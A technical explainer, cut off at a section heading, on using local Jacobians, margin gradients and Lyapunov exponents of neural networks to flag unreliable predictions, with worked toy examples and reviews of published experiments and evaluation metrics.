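# Local Jacobian analysis as an early warning for unreliable model predictions

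## What is a local Jacobian, and how might it warn of a bad prediction?

Local Jacobian analysis measures how strongly a trained machine-learning model's output responds to small changes in a particular input. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives that gives, for each output and each input variable, the rate at which the output changes when only that variable changes slightly. Researchers use Jacobians for purposes such as training models that resist tampering and explaining why some models do better than others on new data. They might also help detect bad predictions. A deployed classifier returns an answer for every input before anyone knows the correct one, but operators can compute a Jacobian without the correct answer. If Jacobians could distinguish reliable predictions from unreliable ones, operators would have a warning before a mistake does harm.

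### The Jacobian of a small model

A trained model is a function that turns many numbers into a few. For example, a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers, and a classifier that sorts such photographs into ten classes turns them into ten raw scores, called logits, one per class. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. The model predicts the class with the largest logit, and practitioners usually call that class's softmax probability the model's confidence. The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of a rival class. Where the smallest margin reaches zero, the predicted class ties with a rival, and beyond that point the prediction changes.

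Two inputs and two classes are enough to see how the Jacobian works. Let the logit of class A be 3x₁ − 1 and the logit of class B be 2x₁² + 5x₂. At the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −0.2 the logits are 2 and 1, so the model predicts A with a margin of 1 and a confidence of 0.73. Differentiating each logit with respect to each input, and putting in x₁ = 1, gives the Jacobian J at this input:

| | per unit of x₁ | per unit of x₂ |
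|---|---|---|
| logit of A | 3 | 0 |
| logit of B | 4 | 5 |

Multiplying J by a small input change gives the approximate change in the logits. Replacing the model by this straight-line approximation is linearization.

The overall sensitivity, meaning the size of the output change per unit of input change, depends on the direction in which the input moves, so no single entry of the table gives it. Every matrix has a set of mutually perpendicular input directions that it turns into mutually perpendicular output directions, and the singular values are the factors by which it stretches a change along each of them. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the transpose of J times J. Here that product has the rows (25, 20) and (20, 25) and the eigenvalues 45 and 5, so the singular values are about 6.71 and 2.24. The larger one applies when x₁ and x₂ rise by equal amounts, because their effects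 on B's logit, given in the bottom row, add up (4 + 5). The smaller one applies when x₁ rises as much as x₂ falls, because those effects nearly cancel (4 − 5).

A step of length 0.1 in the most sensitive direction raises each input by about 0.071. The Jacobian predicts that A's logit rises by 0.21 and B's by 0.64; the actual increases are 0.21 and 0.65. The margin shrinks from 1 to 0.57, and the confidence drops from 0.73 to 0.64. The linearization is good here, with an error of about 0.01. This error comes from the squared term in B's logit, so a step ten times as long makes it a hundred times as large. The analysis is "local" because the Jacobian differs from place to place. At x₁ = 3, for example, its largest singular value is 13.3, about twice its earlier value. A guarantee about a whole neighbourhood needs another quantity, the local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of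 output change to input change within that neighbourhood.

A real model's Jacobian may have millions of entries, so a warning score has to reduce it to one number. The largest singular value, or spectral norm, measures the worst case. The Frobenius norm measures an average. It is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, here √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) ≈ 7.07, or equivalently the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) derives that if independent random noise of variance ε disturbs every input variable, the expected squared change in the output is ε times the squared Frobenius norm.

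The "average" of 7.07 exceeds the "worst case" of 6.71 because the noise disturbs two variables at once, which makes its squared length average 2ε. Per unit of length, the typical stretch is 7.07/√2, or 5. With many inputs, the two measures can differ greatly. If the Jacobian for the 3,072-number photograph has one singular value of 10 and the rest are zero, a change in the worst direction grows tenfold, while a change in a random direction typically shrinks to about 0.18 of its length because nearly all of it lies in directions that don't affect the output.

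*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) notes that there is no single definition of a "large" Jacobian. It uses another summary, which for its matrices amounts to the sum of the singular values (8.94 in the example above). Two papers that both report "the Jacobian norm" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

Papers that use a Jacobian may not all mean the same one. The input Jacobian contains the derivatives of a model's outputs with respect to its inputs, which change with every case. The parameter Jacobian contains the derivatives with respect to the weights, which training has fixed. In the model y = wx with w = 3, the derivative with respect to the input is always 3, while the derivative with respect to the weight is x, which may be tiny or huge. The input Jacobian measures how the outputs would change if the case were slightly different, and the parameter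 Jacobian measures how they would change if training had ended with slightly different weights. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026), for example, uses the parameter Jacobian to track how disturbances of the weights affect the output.

Some published scores mix sensitivity to the input with sensitivity to the weights. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) adds random noise to a language model's input embeddings, the vectors that stand for the words of the prompt, and measures how much the gradient with respect to the weights of the model's last block changes. If such a score flags bad predictions well, that is only indirect evidence that the input Jacobian does too, and vice versa.

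### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics is much older than machine learning. Laboratories have long had to work out how uncertainty in their measurements carries over to the results they calculate. The standard reference, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (JCGM, 2023), cites an 1823 treatise by Gauss among its sources for the method. For independent inputs, the rule in JCGM (2008) is to multiply each input's uncertainty by the matching partial derivative, square the products, add them up and take the square root. Metrologists often call these derivatives sensitivity coefficients. With an uncertainty of 0.01 in both inputs of the toy model, the rule gives an uncertainty of 0.03 for A's logit and about 0.064 for B's. The squares of these add up to 50 × 0.01², where 50 is the squared Frobenius norm found earlier. The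 guide adds that strongly curved functions need further terms, and the longer step above showed the same weakness.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that networks classified correctly and used optimization to search for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a change that a person could hardly see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Their experiments on handwritten digits also show that worst-case changes do far more damage than random ones. Changes designed against a given network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Accuracy was still 51% under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable.

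Most of the research that followed was about attack and defence. Novak and colleagues later suggested using sensitivity as a sign of trustworthiness, calling the Jacobian norm "a promising quantity to consider" for confidence estimation.

### Fragile is not the same as wrong

The hypothesis is that a prediction is less reliable if a tiny change to the input would alter it. A change too small to see does not normally turn a cat into a dog, so if the predicted class flips under such a change, the model must be wrong about at least one of the two images. This argument doesn't establish which one. In the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, the model was always wrong about the altered image and right about the original, however fragile that original prediction was. Their result also rules out a monitor that only checks whether such a change exists, because if nearly every image has one, the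 monitor will warn about nearly every prediction. The degree of sensitivity, compared across inputs, might still be informative.

Nor does stability prove much. Where neither the prediction nor the true class changes anywhere near an input, the model is either right throughout that neighbourhood or wrong throughout it. That leaves four combinations, all of them familiar from ordinary life:

| | Right | Wrong |
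|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | A cashier reads a clearly printed price tag. Dimmer light or a crease would make no difference. | A wall clock that nobody put forward in spring looks the same from every corner of the room, and it is an hour slow. |
| **Fragile** | A line judge calls a tennis ball out, correctly, when it missed the line by a millimetre. | On a crackling phone line a listener takes "fifty" for "fifteen". Slightly less noise would have changed the answer. |

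A sensitivity score might catch the misheard number, but it also tends to raise a false alarm over the tennis ball. It cannot detect the clock error, which is a stable error, meaning a wrong prediction that small changes to the input do not alter.

Metrologists have long distinguished uncertainty from error. JCGM explains that a result with a large uncertainty can be very close to the true value, and that an unrecognized systematic effect adds to the error without being included in the calculated uncertainty. That uncertainty is calculated from partial derivatives, so the same warning applies to Jacobians.

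The best evidence on how common stable errors are in current models concerns large language models, and it is partly indirect. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model's default answer and 15 further samples were all wrong and all agreed in meaning. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models from 2024, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer as the models grew. The self-consistent errors did not, and on one set of science questions they rose slightly. This test repeats the question instead of altering it, so it measures something related to, but different from, stability under small input changes. Liew and colleagues study a closer match, "stubborn hallucinations", which they define as false answers whose probabilities change little, on average, under small random changes to the input embeddings. They point out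 that true, well-learned answers are stable in the same way, so they look for a difference between the two in the model's weights.

Sensitivity can also fail to indicate error in two other ways. First, linear classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples too, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) stresses, but a linear classifier's logits have the same Jacobian at every input. The Jacobian's norm therefore cannot rank one prediction below another, and any ranking has to come from the margin. Second, a large change in the logits need not bring the prediction closer to another class. If all the logits rise by the same amount, every margin stays the same. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) makes the general point that the predicted class does not necessarily change in a region of extreme deformation.

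### How to judge a warning score

A sensitivity score can be wrong about many individual cases and still be useful if bad predictions tend to score higher than good ones. Researchers test this by computing the score for inputs with known answers, then comparing the scores of good and bad predictions.

Researchers first have to decide whether "bad" means a wrong prediction or a prediction on an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one from a different source than the training data, such as a photograph of a lorry given to a model that reads digits. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) rightly treats these as two separate problems, since a model can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. It proposes the largest softmax probability as a simple baseline for both. Every classifier supplies that number without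 extra computation, so a Jacobian score has to provide useful information beyond it.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen correct one. For example, suppose five predictions have scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and the ones at 0.4 and 0.9 are wrong. The wrong prediction has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

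An operator will probably care more about false alarms at a fixed detection rate. Catching both errors means flagging everything from 0.4 upwards, which also flags one of the three correct predictions, a false-alarm rate of 33%. Papers commonly fix a rate at 95%, but they differ in which rate they fix. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts normal inputs as the positive cases, so its "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of OOD inputs that pass as normal when 95% of normal inputs do, not the false-alarm rate.

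Neither measure depends on how rare errors are. Among 10,000 predictions with 100 errors, a score that flags 95% of the errors and 20% of the correct predictions produces 95 true alarms and 1,980 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in twenty is true.

An overall AUROC can also hide complete failure on one kind of error. Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a language model's repeated answers differ in meaning. On science questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, it reached an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for self-consistent errors, which the model repeated across samples. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) similarly warns that equal AUROC values can conceal different concentrations of high-confidence errors.

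Selective prediction tests the score in a setting closer to practice. The model answers only when the score is favourable, and a person or another system handles the rest. Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. If the model in the example answers the three cases with the lowest scores, coverage is 60% and selective risk is one in three, compared with two in five when it answers everything. Some papers may instead count accepted errors as a share of all inputs, which here would be one in five, so comparing papers requires checking which denominator each one uses.

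*ShiftGuard* (2026) reports selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the average over every possible coverage. For the five predictions, this average is about 0.20. Even a perfect ranking would leave it above zero, because full coverage includes the errors. Some papers therefore subtract the best achievable value, here 0.13, and *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses the difference to compare scores for language models that may decline to answer.

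All of these measures depend only on the order of the scores. *ShiftGuard* tests separately whether a score can be read as a probability, and a raw Jacobian norm cannot. A Frobenius norm of 7.07 corresponds to no particular chance of error, and rescaling the inputs changes it. Before the norm can trigger an alarm, someone has to choose a threshold using labelled examples that resemble the cases the model will be used on.

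## Where in the model should sensitivity be measured?

A classifier's hidden layers turn the input into an internal representation, a final layer called the readout turns that representation into logits, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Each of these three outputs has its own Jacobian with respect to the input, and ranking the same inputs by sensitivity can give opposite orders depending on which Jacobian is used.

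This happens even in the toy model of the previous section. With x₂ fixed at −0.2, its logits are about twice as sensitive at x₁ = 3 as at x₁ = 1. But at x₁ = 3 the model predicts class B with a margin of 9 and a confidence of 0.9999, and a small step barely changes that confidence. An output's gradient is its row of the Jacobian, and the gradient's length is the output's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction. For the probability of class A, this length is 1.00 at x₁ = 1 and 0.0013 at x₁ = 3. A monitor that used the logits would therefore warn about x₁ = 3 before x₁ = 1, and one that used the probabilities would do the reverse.

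### Before or after softmax

The chain rule explains the reversal. The Jacobian of the probabilities is the matrix of softmax's own derivatives multiplied by the logit Jacobian. With two classes this simplifies to

gradient of p = p(1 − p) × gradient of the margin,

where p is the probability of one class and the margin is that class's margin over the other. At x₁ = 1 the margin's gradient is (−1, −5), which has length 5.10, and p(1 − p) is 0.197, so the product is 1.00. At x₁ = 3 the margin's gradient is twice as long, at 10.3, but p(1 − p) is only 0.00012.

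The factor p(1 − p) depends only on the confidence. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. It falls by a factor of 240 between a confidence of 0.6 and one of 0.999, so the margin's gradient would have to be 240 times as long at the more confident input for the two inputs to have the same measured sensitivity. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) derives the same factor for conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of likely classes instead of one. It points out that once the confidence is very high, an input gets practically the same score as one ten times as far from the decision boundary.

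Measuring sensitivity after softmax can miss confident errors. If a network gives a high probability to the wrong class, the derivative of softmax is tiny and so is the Jacobian of the probabilities, which "would mistakenly indicate good generalization" (Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran, 2020, *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*). The paper compared networks of four types (VGG13, VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet34) that classify CIFAR-10 images. Across these networks, the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian had a correlation of 0.414 with test loss when computed before softmax, but only 0.116 after. It also measured the variance of the change in output when random noise was added to the images. This variance correlated more strongly with test loss, at 0.648 before softmax and 0.381 after.

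Each data point in this comparison is a whole network, so the result is only indirect evidence about which predictions of a single network are wrong. It still affects how to interpret earlier work, because Novak and colleagues computed their Jacobian norm after softmax, and some of the norm's agreement with confidence comes from the softmax itself.

Logits have a different weakness. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same function of the input to every logit changes every logit's gradient but leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, if we add 10x₂ to both logits of the toy model, the largest singular value at x₁ = 1 rises from 6.71 to 18.7, although every prediction and confidence stays the same. An added function that is steep in some places and flat in others could rank the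 inputs by sensitivity in almost any order. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so a shared function doesn't affect it and the loss does nothing to prevent one.

The margin doesn't have this ambiguity, because a function added to every logit cancels out of it. Its gradient also lacks the factor p(1 − p), so it does not shrink automatically as confidence grows. The gradient still depends on the scale of the logits, so halving them all halves the gradient without changing any predicted class. This scale doesn't affect how one model's inputs rank, but an alarm threshold set for one model may be useless for another.

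### Finite-time Lyapunov exponents

Several papers on this question report sensitivity as a Lyapunov exponent, a quantity from dynamical systems theory that measures how fast two nearly identical starting states drift apart. The classic example is weather, where this growth of small differences limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however good the initial data. As *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) recounts, Lorenz found such growth in 1963 in a three-variable model of atmospheric convection.

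A network fits the same description if its layers count as time steps. The input is the starting state, and each layer maps the current state to the next one. The finite-time maximum Lyapunov exponent at an input x is

λ(x) = (1/k) ln σ₁(x),

where k is the number of layers up to the place of measurement and σ₁ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian from the input to that place. With 16 layers and a σ₁ of 6.71, the exponent is 1.90/16 ≈ 0.12, which means that a small change in the most sensitive direction grows by about 13% per layer on average. A negative exponent means that small changes shrink in every direction.

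The classical Lyapunov exponent is the limit of the finite-time exponent after infinitely many steps. A network has a fixed and fairly small number of layers, so *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* concludes that only the finite-time version makes sense for depth. The limit would also be no use as a warning, because in a network with random weights it is the same for every input, as Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) explain in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*.

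The exponent ranks the inputs of one network in the same order as the largest singular value, because taking the logarithm and dividing by the same depth for every input both preserve order. The two scores therefore have the same AUROC. The dynamical view adds questions about geometry, above all whether the inputs with the highest exponents form ridges and whether those ridges lie along the decision boundary.

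### The ideal two-class classifier

Panahi and colleagues answer this question for a case simple enough to solve exactly. Two classes are equally common, and the inputs of each class form a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ in every direction. The best possible boundary lies halfway between the centres of the two clouds, perpendicular to the line joining them. Let r be an input's signed distance from this boundary, positive on the side of class 1. Let a, the class separation, be the distance between the centres divided by σ².

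Since the classes are equally common, the odds of class 1 equal the density of its cloud at the input divided by the density of the other cloud. The logarithm of these odds works out to a·r. The probability of class 1 is therefore

p = 1/(1 + e^(−ar)).

The derivative of p with respect to r is a·p(1 − p). Moving parallel to the boundary does not change p, so this is the only nonzero singular value, and the most sensitive direction is perpendicular to the boundary. Panahi and colleagues write the same quantity as (a/4) sech²(ar/2), where sech z is 2/(e^z + e^(−z)). The two forms agree because p(1 − p) equals 1/(e^(ar/2) + e^(−ar/2))².

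The table gives the values for a = 2. Its last two columns show the sensitivity of the logit under two training losses.

| Distance r | Confidence | Chance of error | Sensitivity of the probability | Sensitivity of the logit (cross-entropy) | Sensitivity of the logit (squared error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 12% | 0.21 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.25% | 0.005 | 2 | 0.01 |

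The sensitivity of the probability peaks on the boundary, forming the ridge that the dynamical view suggests. But a is the same for every input, and p(1 − p) always falls as confidence rises, so ranking inputs from most to least sensitive gives the same order as ranking them from least to most confident. In this model, the Jacobian score therefore has the same AUROC as ordinary confidence and offers no advantage over it.

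Confident errors look safe for the same reason. At r = 3, about one input in 400 belongs to the other class, and the model misclassifies it with a confidence of 0.998 and a sensitivity of 0.005, a hundredth of the value at the boundary. Every correctly classified input at that distance has the same confidence and sensitivity. No other score computed from the input could tell these errors from the correct predictions, because p is the true chance of class 1 and the input contains no further information about its class. Sensitivity can add something to confidence only where a real model's probabilities differ from the true ones, for example because it is overconfident on some kinds of input, and the theorem does not cover such models.

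The theory also assumes that the network is flexible enough to represent the best solution and that training finds it, as if with unlimited data. To test how close a small network comes to this, Panahi and colleagues trained one with two inputs, four hidden neurons and one output on 20,000 points. It classified 83.67% of 30,000 test points correctly, compared with 83.69% for the best possible rule, and its average sensitivity peaked at 0.507, where the theory predicts 0.5. This confirms the algebra in the setting where they derived it, but it is weak evidence about large networks.

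Sensitivity no longer matches confidence exactly when the classes have unequal spreads. In *Category learning in deep neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025) study a related measure, the Fisher information, which for two classes is the squared length of p's gradient divided by p(1 − p). They prove that it peaks on the boundary if the gradient of the log odds is the same everywhere, as it is for two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance. Otherwise the peak generally moves off the boundary, though typically not far.

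The same shift occurs for the probability Jacobian. Suppose a single measurement has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in one class, and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 in another, equally common class. Between the two means, the ideal classifier's decision boundary is at 1.42, but its probability is most sensitive at 1.63, where its confidence is 0.60. Its confidence is also 0.60 at 1.19, on the other side of the boundary. The sensitivity is 0.47 at 1.63 and 0.40 at 1.19, so the Jacobian distinguishes two predictions that confidence does not, but both have the same 40% chance of being wrong.

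### The training loss changes the logits

A two-class network often has a single logit, which serves as the margin. In the Gaussian problem, cross-entropy training pushes this logit towards the log odds, a·r. The log odds are linear in r, so their sensitivity equals a at every input. As with any linear classifier, this constant sensitivity cannot rank the inputs, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Training with squared error on targets of −1 and +1 gives a very different result. The network's best output at each input is the average target, 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the +1 class. This curve is steep at the boundary and levels off on both sides. Its sensitivity is twice that of the probability, so that sensitivity ranks inputs exactly as confidence does.

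The two networks make the same prediction for every input. When a paper reports a strong link between logit sensitivity and the decision boundary, the training loss may therefore explain part of that link. Storm and colleagues, like other researchers discussed below, used squared error in their two-dimensional experiments, whereas most classifiers in use are trained with cross-entropy.

The Jacobian can still be useful when the gradient is constant, because it can convert the margin into a distance. Here, dividing the logit a·r by its sensitivity a gives exactly r. The next section examines estimates of this kind.

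### Three or more classes

With three classes, even the sensitivity of the probabilities can be misleading. Panahi and colleagues place the centres of three equally common classes at the corners of an equilateral triangle. On the boundary between two classes, each of the two has probability q and the third has 1 − 2q. Here q ranges from just above 1/3, near the point where all three classes tie, to just below 1/2, where the third class has almost no probability.

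Along this boundary, the largest singular value of the probability Jacobian is proportional to q, which is also the model's confidence there. The score is therefore higher for inputs that the ideal model is less likely to get wrong. The ideal model is wrong about two times in three near the three-way tie and about half the time near a two-way tie, yet the singular value is larger at the two-way tie.

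The boundary can also be a local minimum of sensitivity instead of a peak. This happens when q, the probability of each tied class, is between 1/3 and about 0.379, because sensitivity then rises at first as the input moves away from the boundary. Above 0.379 it falls, as it does with two classes. Suppose q = 0.35, and choose units in which the sensitivity on the boundary equals q. A short step towards one of the tied classes changes the three probabilities from 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30 to 0.46, 0.25 and 0.29. The sensitivity rises from 0.35 to about 0.375, although the model has become more confident. One explanation is that a probability responds most strongly when it is near one half, and this step brings the leading probability closer to one half.

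Panahi and colleagues believe they are the first to report such a minimum. They also trained a network with four hidden neurons and three outputs on 21,000 points, and found a valley at q = 0.35 and a ridge at q = 0.40, as predicted. Their formula extends to more classes with equally spaced centres. With ten classes, the boundary between two of them is a local minimum whenever their tied probability is below 0.30, if the other eight share the remaining probability equally. A model should produce low probabilities like these when it has no good answer, so a monitor ought to catch these cases.

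The direction of greatest sensitivity points straight across the boundary whether the boundary is a ridge or a valley. Researchers can therefore rely on it to find which change to an input would most readily alter the answer, which the Jacobian's size alone does not show.

### Sensitivity that never reaches the output

A hidden layer usually has many more outputs than the classifier has classes, and the readout may give some of them little or no weight. Panahi and colleagues construct a hidden layer with two coordinates, tanh(x₁) and tanh(2(x₁ − 1)), and a readout that uses only the first. The decision boundary is at x₁ = 0, where the first coordinate is zero and steepest, while the second coordinate is steepest at x₁ = 1. The sensitivity that reaches the logit is 1 on the boundary and 0.42 at x₁ = 1, but the sensitivity of the whole hidden layer is 1.01 on the boundary and 2.04 at x₁ = 1.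 A monitor that used the hidden layer would therefore rate the safer input, x₁ = 1, as twice as sensitive because of a coordinate that cannot affect the prediction.

That extra sensitivity could matter if the readout changed. Panahi and colleagues point out that a small change to the readout's weights may expose input directions that had little effect before. This might concern an operator who regularly retrains the last layer, but it is a different risk from the current model making a wrong prediction.

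Two experiments suggest that hidden sensitivity depends heavily on details of training that barely affect the predictions. In the first, Panahi and colleagues trained a small network to separate two interlocking crescents of points, then made two copies and trained both further. They trained the first copy as before, and for the second they added penalties on hidden sensitivity that the readout doesn't use and on sensitivity that doesn't decrease away from the boundary. Of the 4,813 test points they assessed, 19.2% had a higher hidden sensitivity than the nearest point on the boundary in the first copy, compared with only 0.12% in the second. Test accuracy was 96.94% for the first copy and 96.96% for the second.

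The second experiment used neural ODEs, networks whose internal state changes continuously according to a learned differential equation rather than layer by layer. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, trained two designs on a similar pair of crescents. In both, a ridge of high exponents follows the decision boundary. The ridge doesn't lie exactly on the boundary because the exponent describes only the evolving state, not the final linear layer, which also affects the prediction.

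Kuehn and Wöhrer then added a penalty on large exponents. When they applied it to the first design over the whole evolution, it lowered the exponents almost everywhere, but the predictions stayed nearly the same because the final layer amplified the smaller differences more. When they applied it only to the early part, it widened the band of low confidence around the boundary and removed part of the ridge, and the network still separated the classes. A low exponent may therefore mean that the prediction is robust, or only that the final layer does more of the stretching, so Kuehn and Wöhrer advise reading exponents together with the final layer.

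### What trained networks show

Despite these complications, sensitivity measured at a hidden layer tracks errors in at least one trained network. Storm and colleagues trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons each on MNIST's handwritten digits, reaching 98.88% accuracy, and computed the exponent at the last hidden layer. Images near the centre of a digit's cluster had very small or negative exponents, while the regions between clusters had much larger ones. When they altered a 9 step by step until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose as the image approached the decision boundary and fell after the image crossed it.

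On the test images, the error rate was higher where the exponent was higher. Uncertainty was also higher there, as measured in a common way, by the entropy of the averaged prediction of ten networks trained from different random starting weights. Storm and colleagues take both results to confirm that the ridges mark the decision boundaries. They plot these relationships without giving an AUROC, and they do not test whether the exponent predicts errors any better than the network's own softmax confidence. Inputs near a boundary normally have low confidence too, so we cannot tell from the plots whether the exponent adds any information beyond confidence.

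Network width also matters. In a two-dimensional problem with a circular boundary, Storm and colleagues found the sharpest ridges in narrow, deep networks. As they added neurons to each layer, the ridges gradually disappeared because the largest singular value approached the same limit for every input. Very wide networks can classify without these ridges, because their hidden layers spread the inputs over so many dimensions that the readout can separate the classes even if the hidden weights are random. The experiments confirm that such networks make fewer errors as they get wider. A hidden-layer score would be of little use for judging their predictions.

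It is unclear how soon this becomes a problem in practice, because ridges also appear in networks far wider than 20 neurons. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, examined a ResNet-34 whose final hidden layer has 512 units and which classifies 92% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They measured how much the network magnifies a small patch of input space by multiplying the nonzero singular values together, instead of taking only the largest. Along straight lines between pairs of images, the magnification was greatest near the decision boundary. This pattern held in all four blocks of the network and grew stronger with depth. It does not contradict the results of Storm and colleagues, because the measures differ.

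Most of the inputs on those lines are unrealistic blends of two photographs. In a somewhat more realistic test on digits, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found greater average magnification for ambiguous, artificially generated digits than for clean ones. They also found that the ResNet magnifies areas near *incorrect* boundaries, where the predicted class changes but should not. This could help to flag an error near such a boundary, but one cannot tell from the magnification alone whether the boundary is in the right place.

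Whether the pattern appears can also depend on how a network learns its representation. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues repeated the test with Barlow Twins and SimCLR, two methods that learn from images without class labels. With Barlow Twins, magnification again peaked near the boundaries of a classifier trained on the representation. They saw no clear pattern with SimCLR, possibly because it rescales its representations to a fixed length.

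The gradient of the margin therefore seems the best starting point for flagging wrong predictions. It leaves out changes in the hidden layer that the readout discards, and if we keep confidence as a separate number, we can test whether the gradient adds anything to it. The gradient of one margin also takes only one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, whereas a full Jacobian takes roughly one pass per output, or about 512 passes for a hidden layer with 512 units. ResNet-34 was the largest model for which Zavatone-Veth and colleagues had enough compute to do this calculation.

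## How close is an input to a different answer?

A small input change δ changes the margin by about g·δ, where g is the margin's gradient. The prediction changes once the margin falls to zero. According to the linearization, the shortest change that achieves this points straight against the gradient, and its length is

distance ≈ margin / ‖g‖,

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. For a linear classifier, this is exactly the robustness radius, the distance from the input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. For any other classifier it is an estimate.

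In the toy model, the input at x₁ = 1 has a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 5.10, which gives an estimated distance of 0.196. Solving for the nearest boundary point gives a true distance of 0.195. At x₁ = 3, the margin is 9 and the gradient's length is 10.3, so the estimate is 0.87, while the true distance is 1.01. The estimate is worse there because the margin's slope changes more over a longer step. The estimates still rank the two inputs correctly, since the input at x₁ = 3 is about five times as far from a different answer even though it is twice as sensitive.

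With more than two classes, we compute the distance to every class other than the predicted one and take the smallest. The nearest class may not be the one with the second-highest logit. If the margin over one class is 2 with a gradient of length 4, and the margin over another is 3 with a gradient of length 12, the distances are 2/4 = 0.5 and 3/12 = 0.25, so the class with the lower logit is closer.

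The formula also depends on how we measure the size of a change. If every input variable can change by up to the same amount, the divisor is the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, an example of what *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the dual norm. The toy input at x₁ = 1 then has a distance of 1/(1 + 5), or about 0.17 per variable.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) repeats this estimate to search for the boundary. The method moves the input to where the linearization places the boundary, computes new gradients there, and continues until the class changes. From x₁ = 3 in the toy model, the first step leaves a margin of 1.17, and two more steps bring the input almost exactly to the boundary, at a distance of 1.03 from the start. The nearest boundary point is at 1.01. The search ends slightly further away because each step follows the current gradient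 without reconsidering the earlier steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the method may miss the smallest change, but they believe it usually comes close. For the image classifier GoogLeNet, the changes it found averaged only 0.19% of the image's length, and each search took 0.8 seconds on a graphics card of the time.

If a search finds an input that changes the predicted class, the robustness radius is at most the distance to that input. A closer one may still exist, so *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) treats the results of all such searches as empirical estimates. The one-step formula guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound on the radius. To guarantee a minimum distance, we would have to divide the margin by its local Lipschitz constant instead of its gradient at one point, as *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) does in its main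 theorem. The next section discusses how to bound that constant.

### Equal confidence, unequal distance

Suppose a two-class model gives two inputs the same margin of 2, and therefore the same confidence of 0.88, but its gradient is four times as long at the second input:

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 2 |
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Length of the margin's gradient | 4 | 16 |
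| Linearized distance | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Predictions that flip under noise of scale 0.25 | 2% | 31% |

The last row assumes independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.25 on every input variable. Under the linearization, the change in the margin is normally distributed with standard deviation σ‖g‖, which is 1 for the first input and 4 for the second. The prediction flips if the margin falls by more than 2, which is two standard deviations for the first input and half a standard deviation for the second. In general, the probability of a flip is Φ(−distance/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

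These two inputs have the same confidence, so the gradient can provide information that confidence does not. Whether it does in a given model depends on how much the gradient's length varies between inputs. In the Gaussian problem of Panahi and colleagues, cross-entropy training produces the same gradient everywhere, so ranking inputs by distance gives the same order as ranking them by margin.

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) tested image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, using a minimum-distance search to estimate the robustness radius of 10,000 test images for each model. In most of these models, the margin alone ranked the images much as the radius did, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. A monitor for such a model could therefore skip the gradient with little loss of accuracy in ranking inputs. The correlation was weaker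 in two models, both trained with methods designed to increase the distance to the boundary. The paper did not extend the comparison to ordinary models, where nearly every image is so close to a boundary that Ngnawé and colleagues doubt the radius means much.

### How far to trust the straight line

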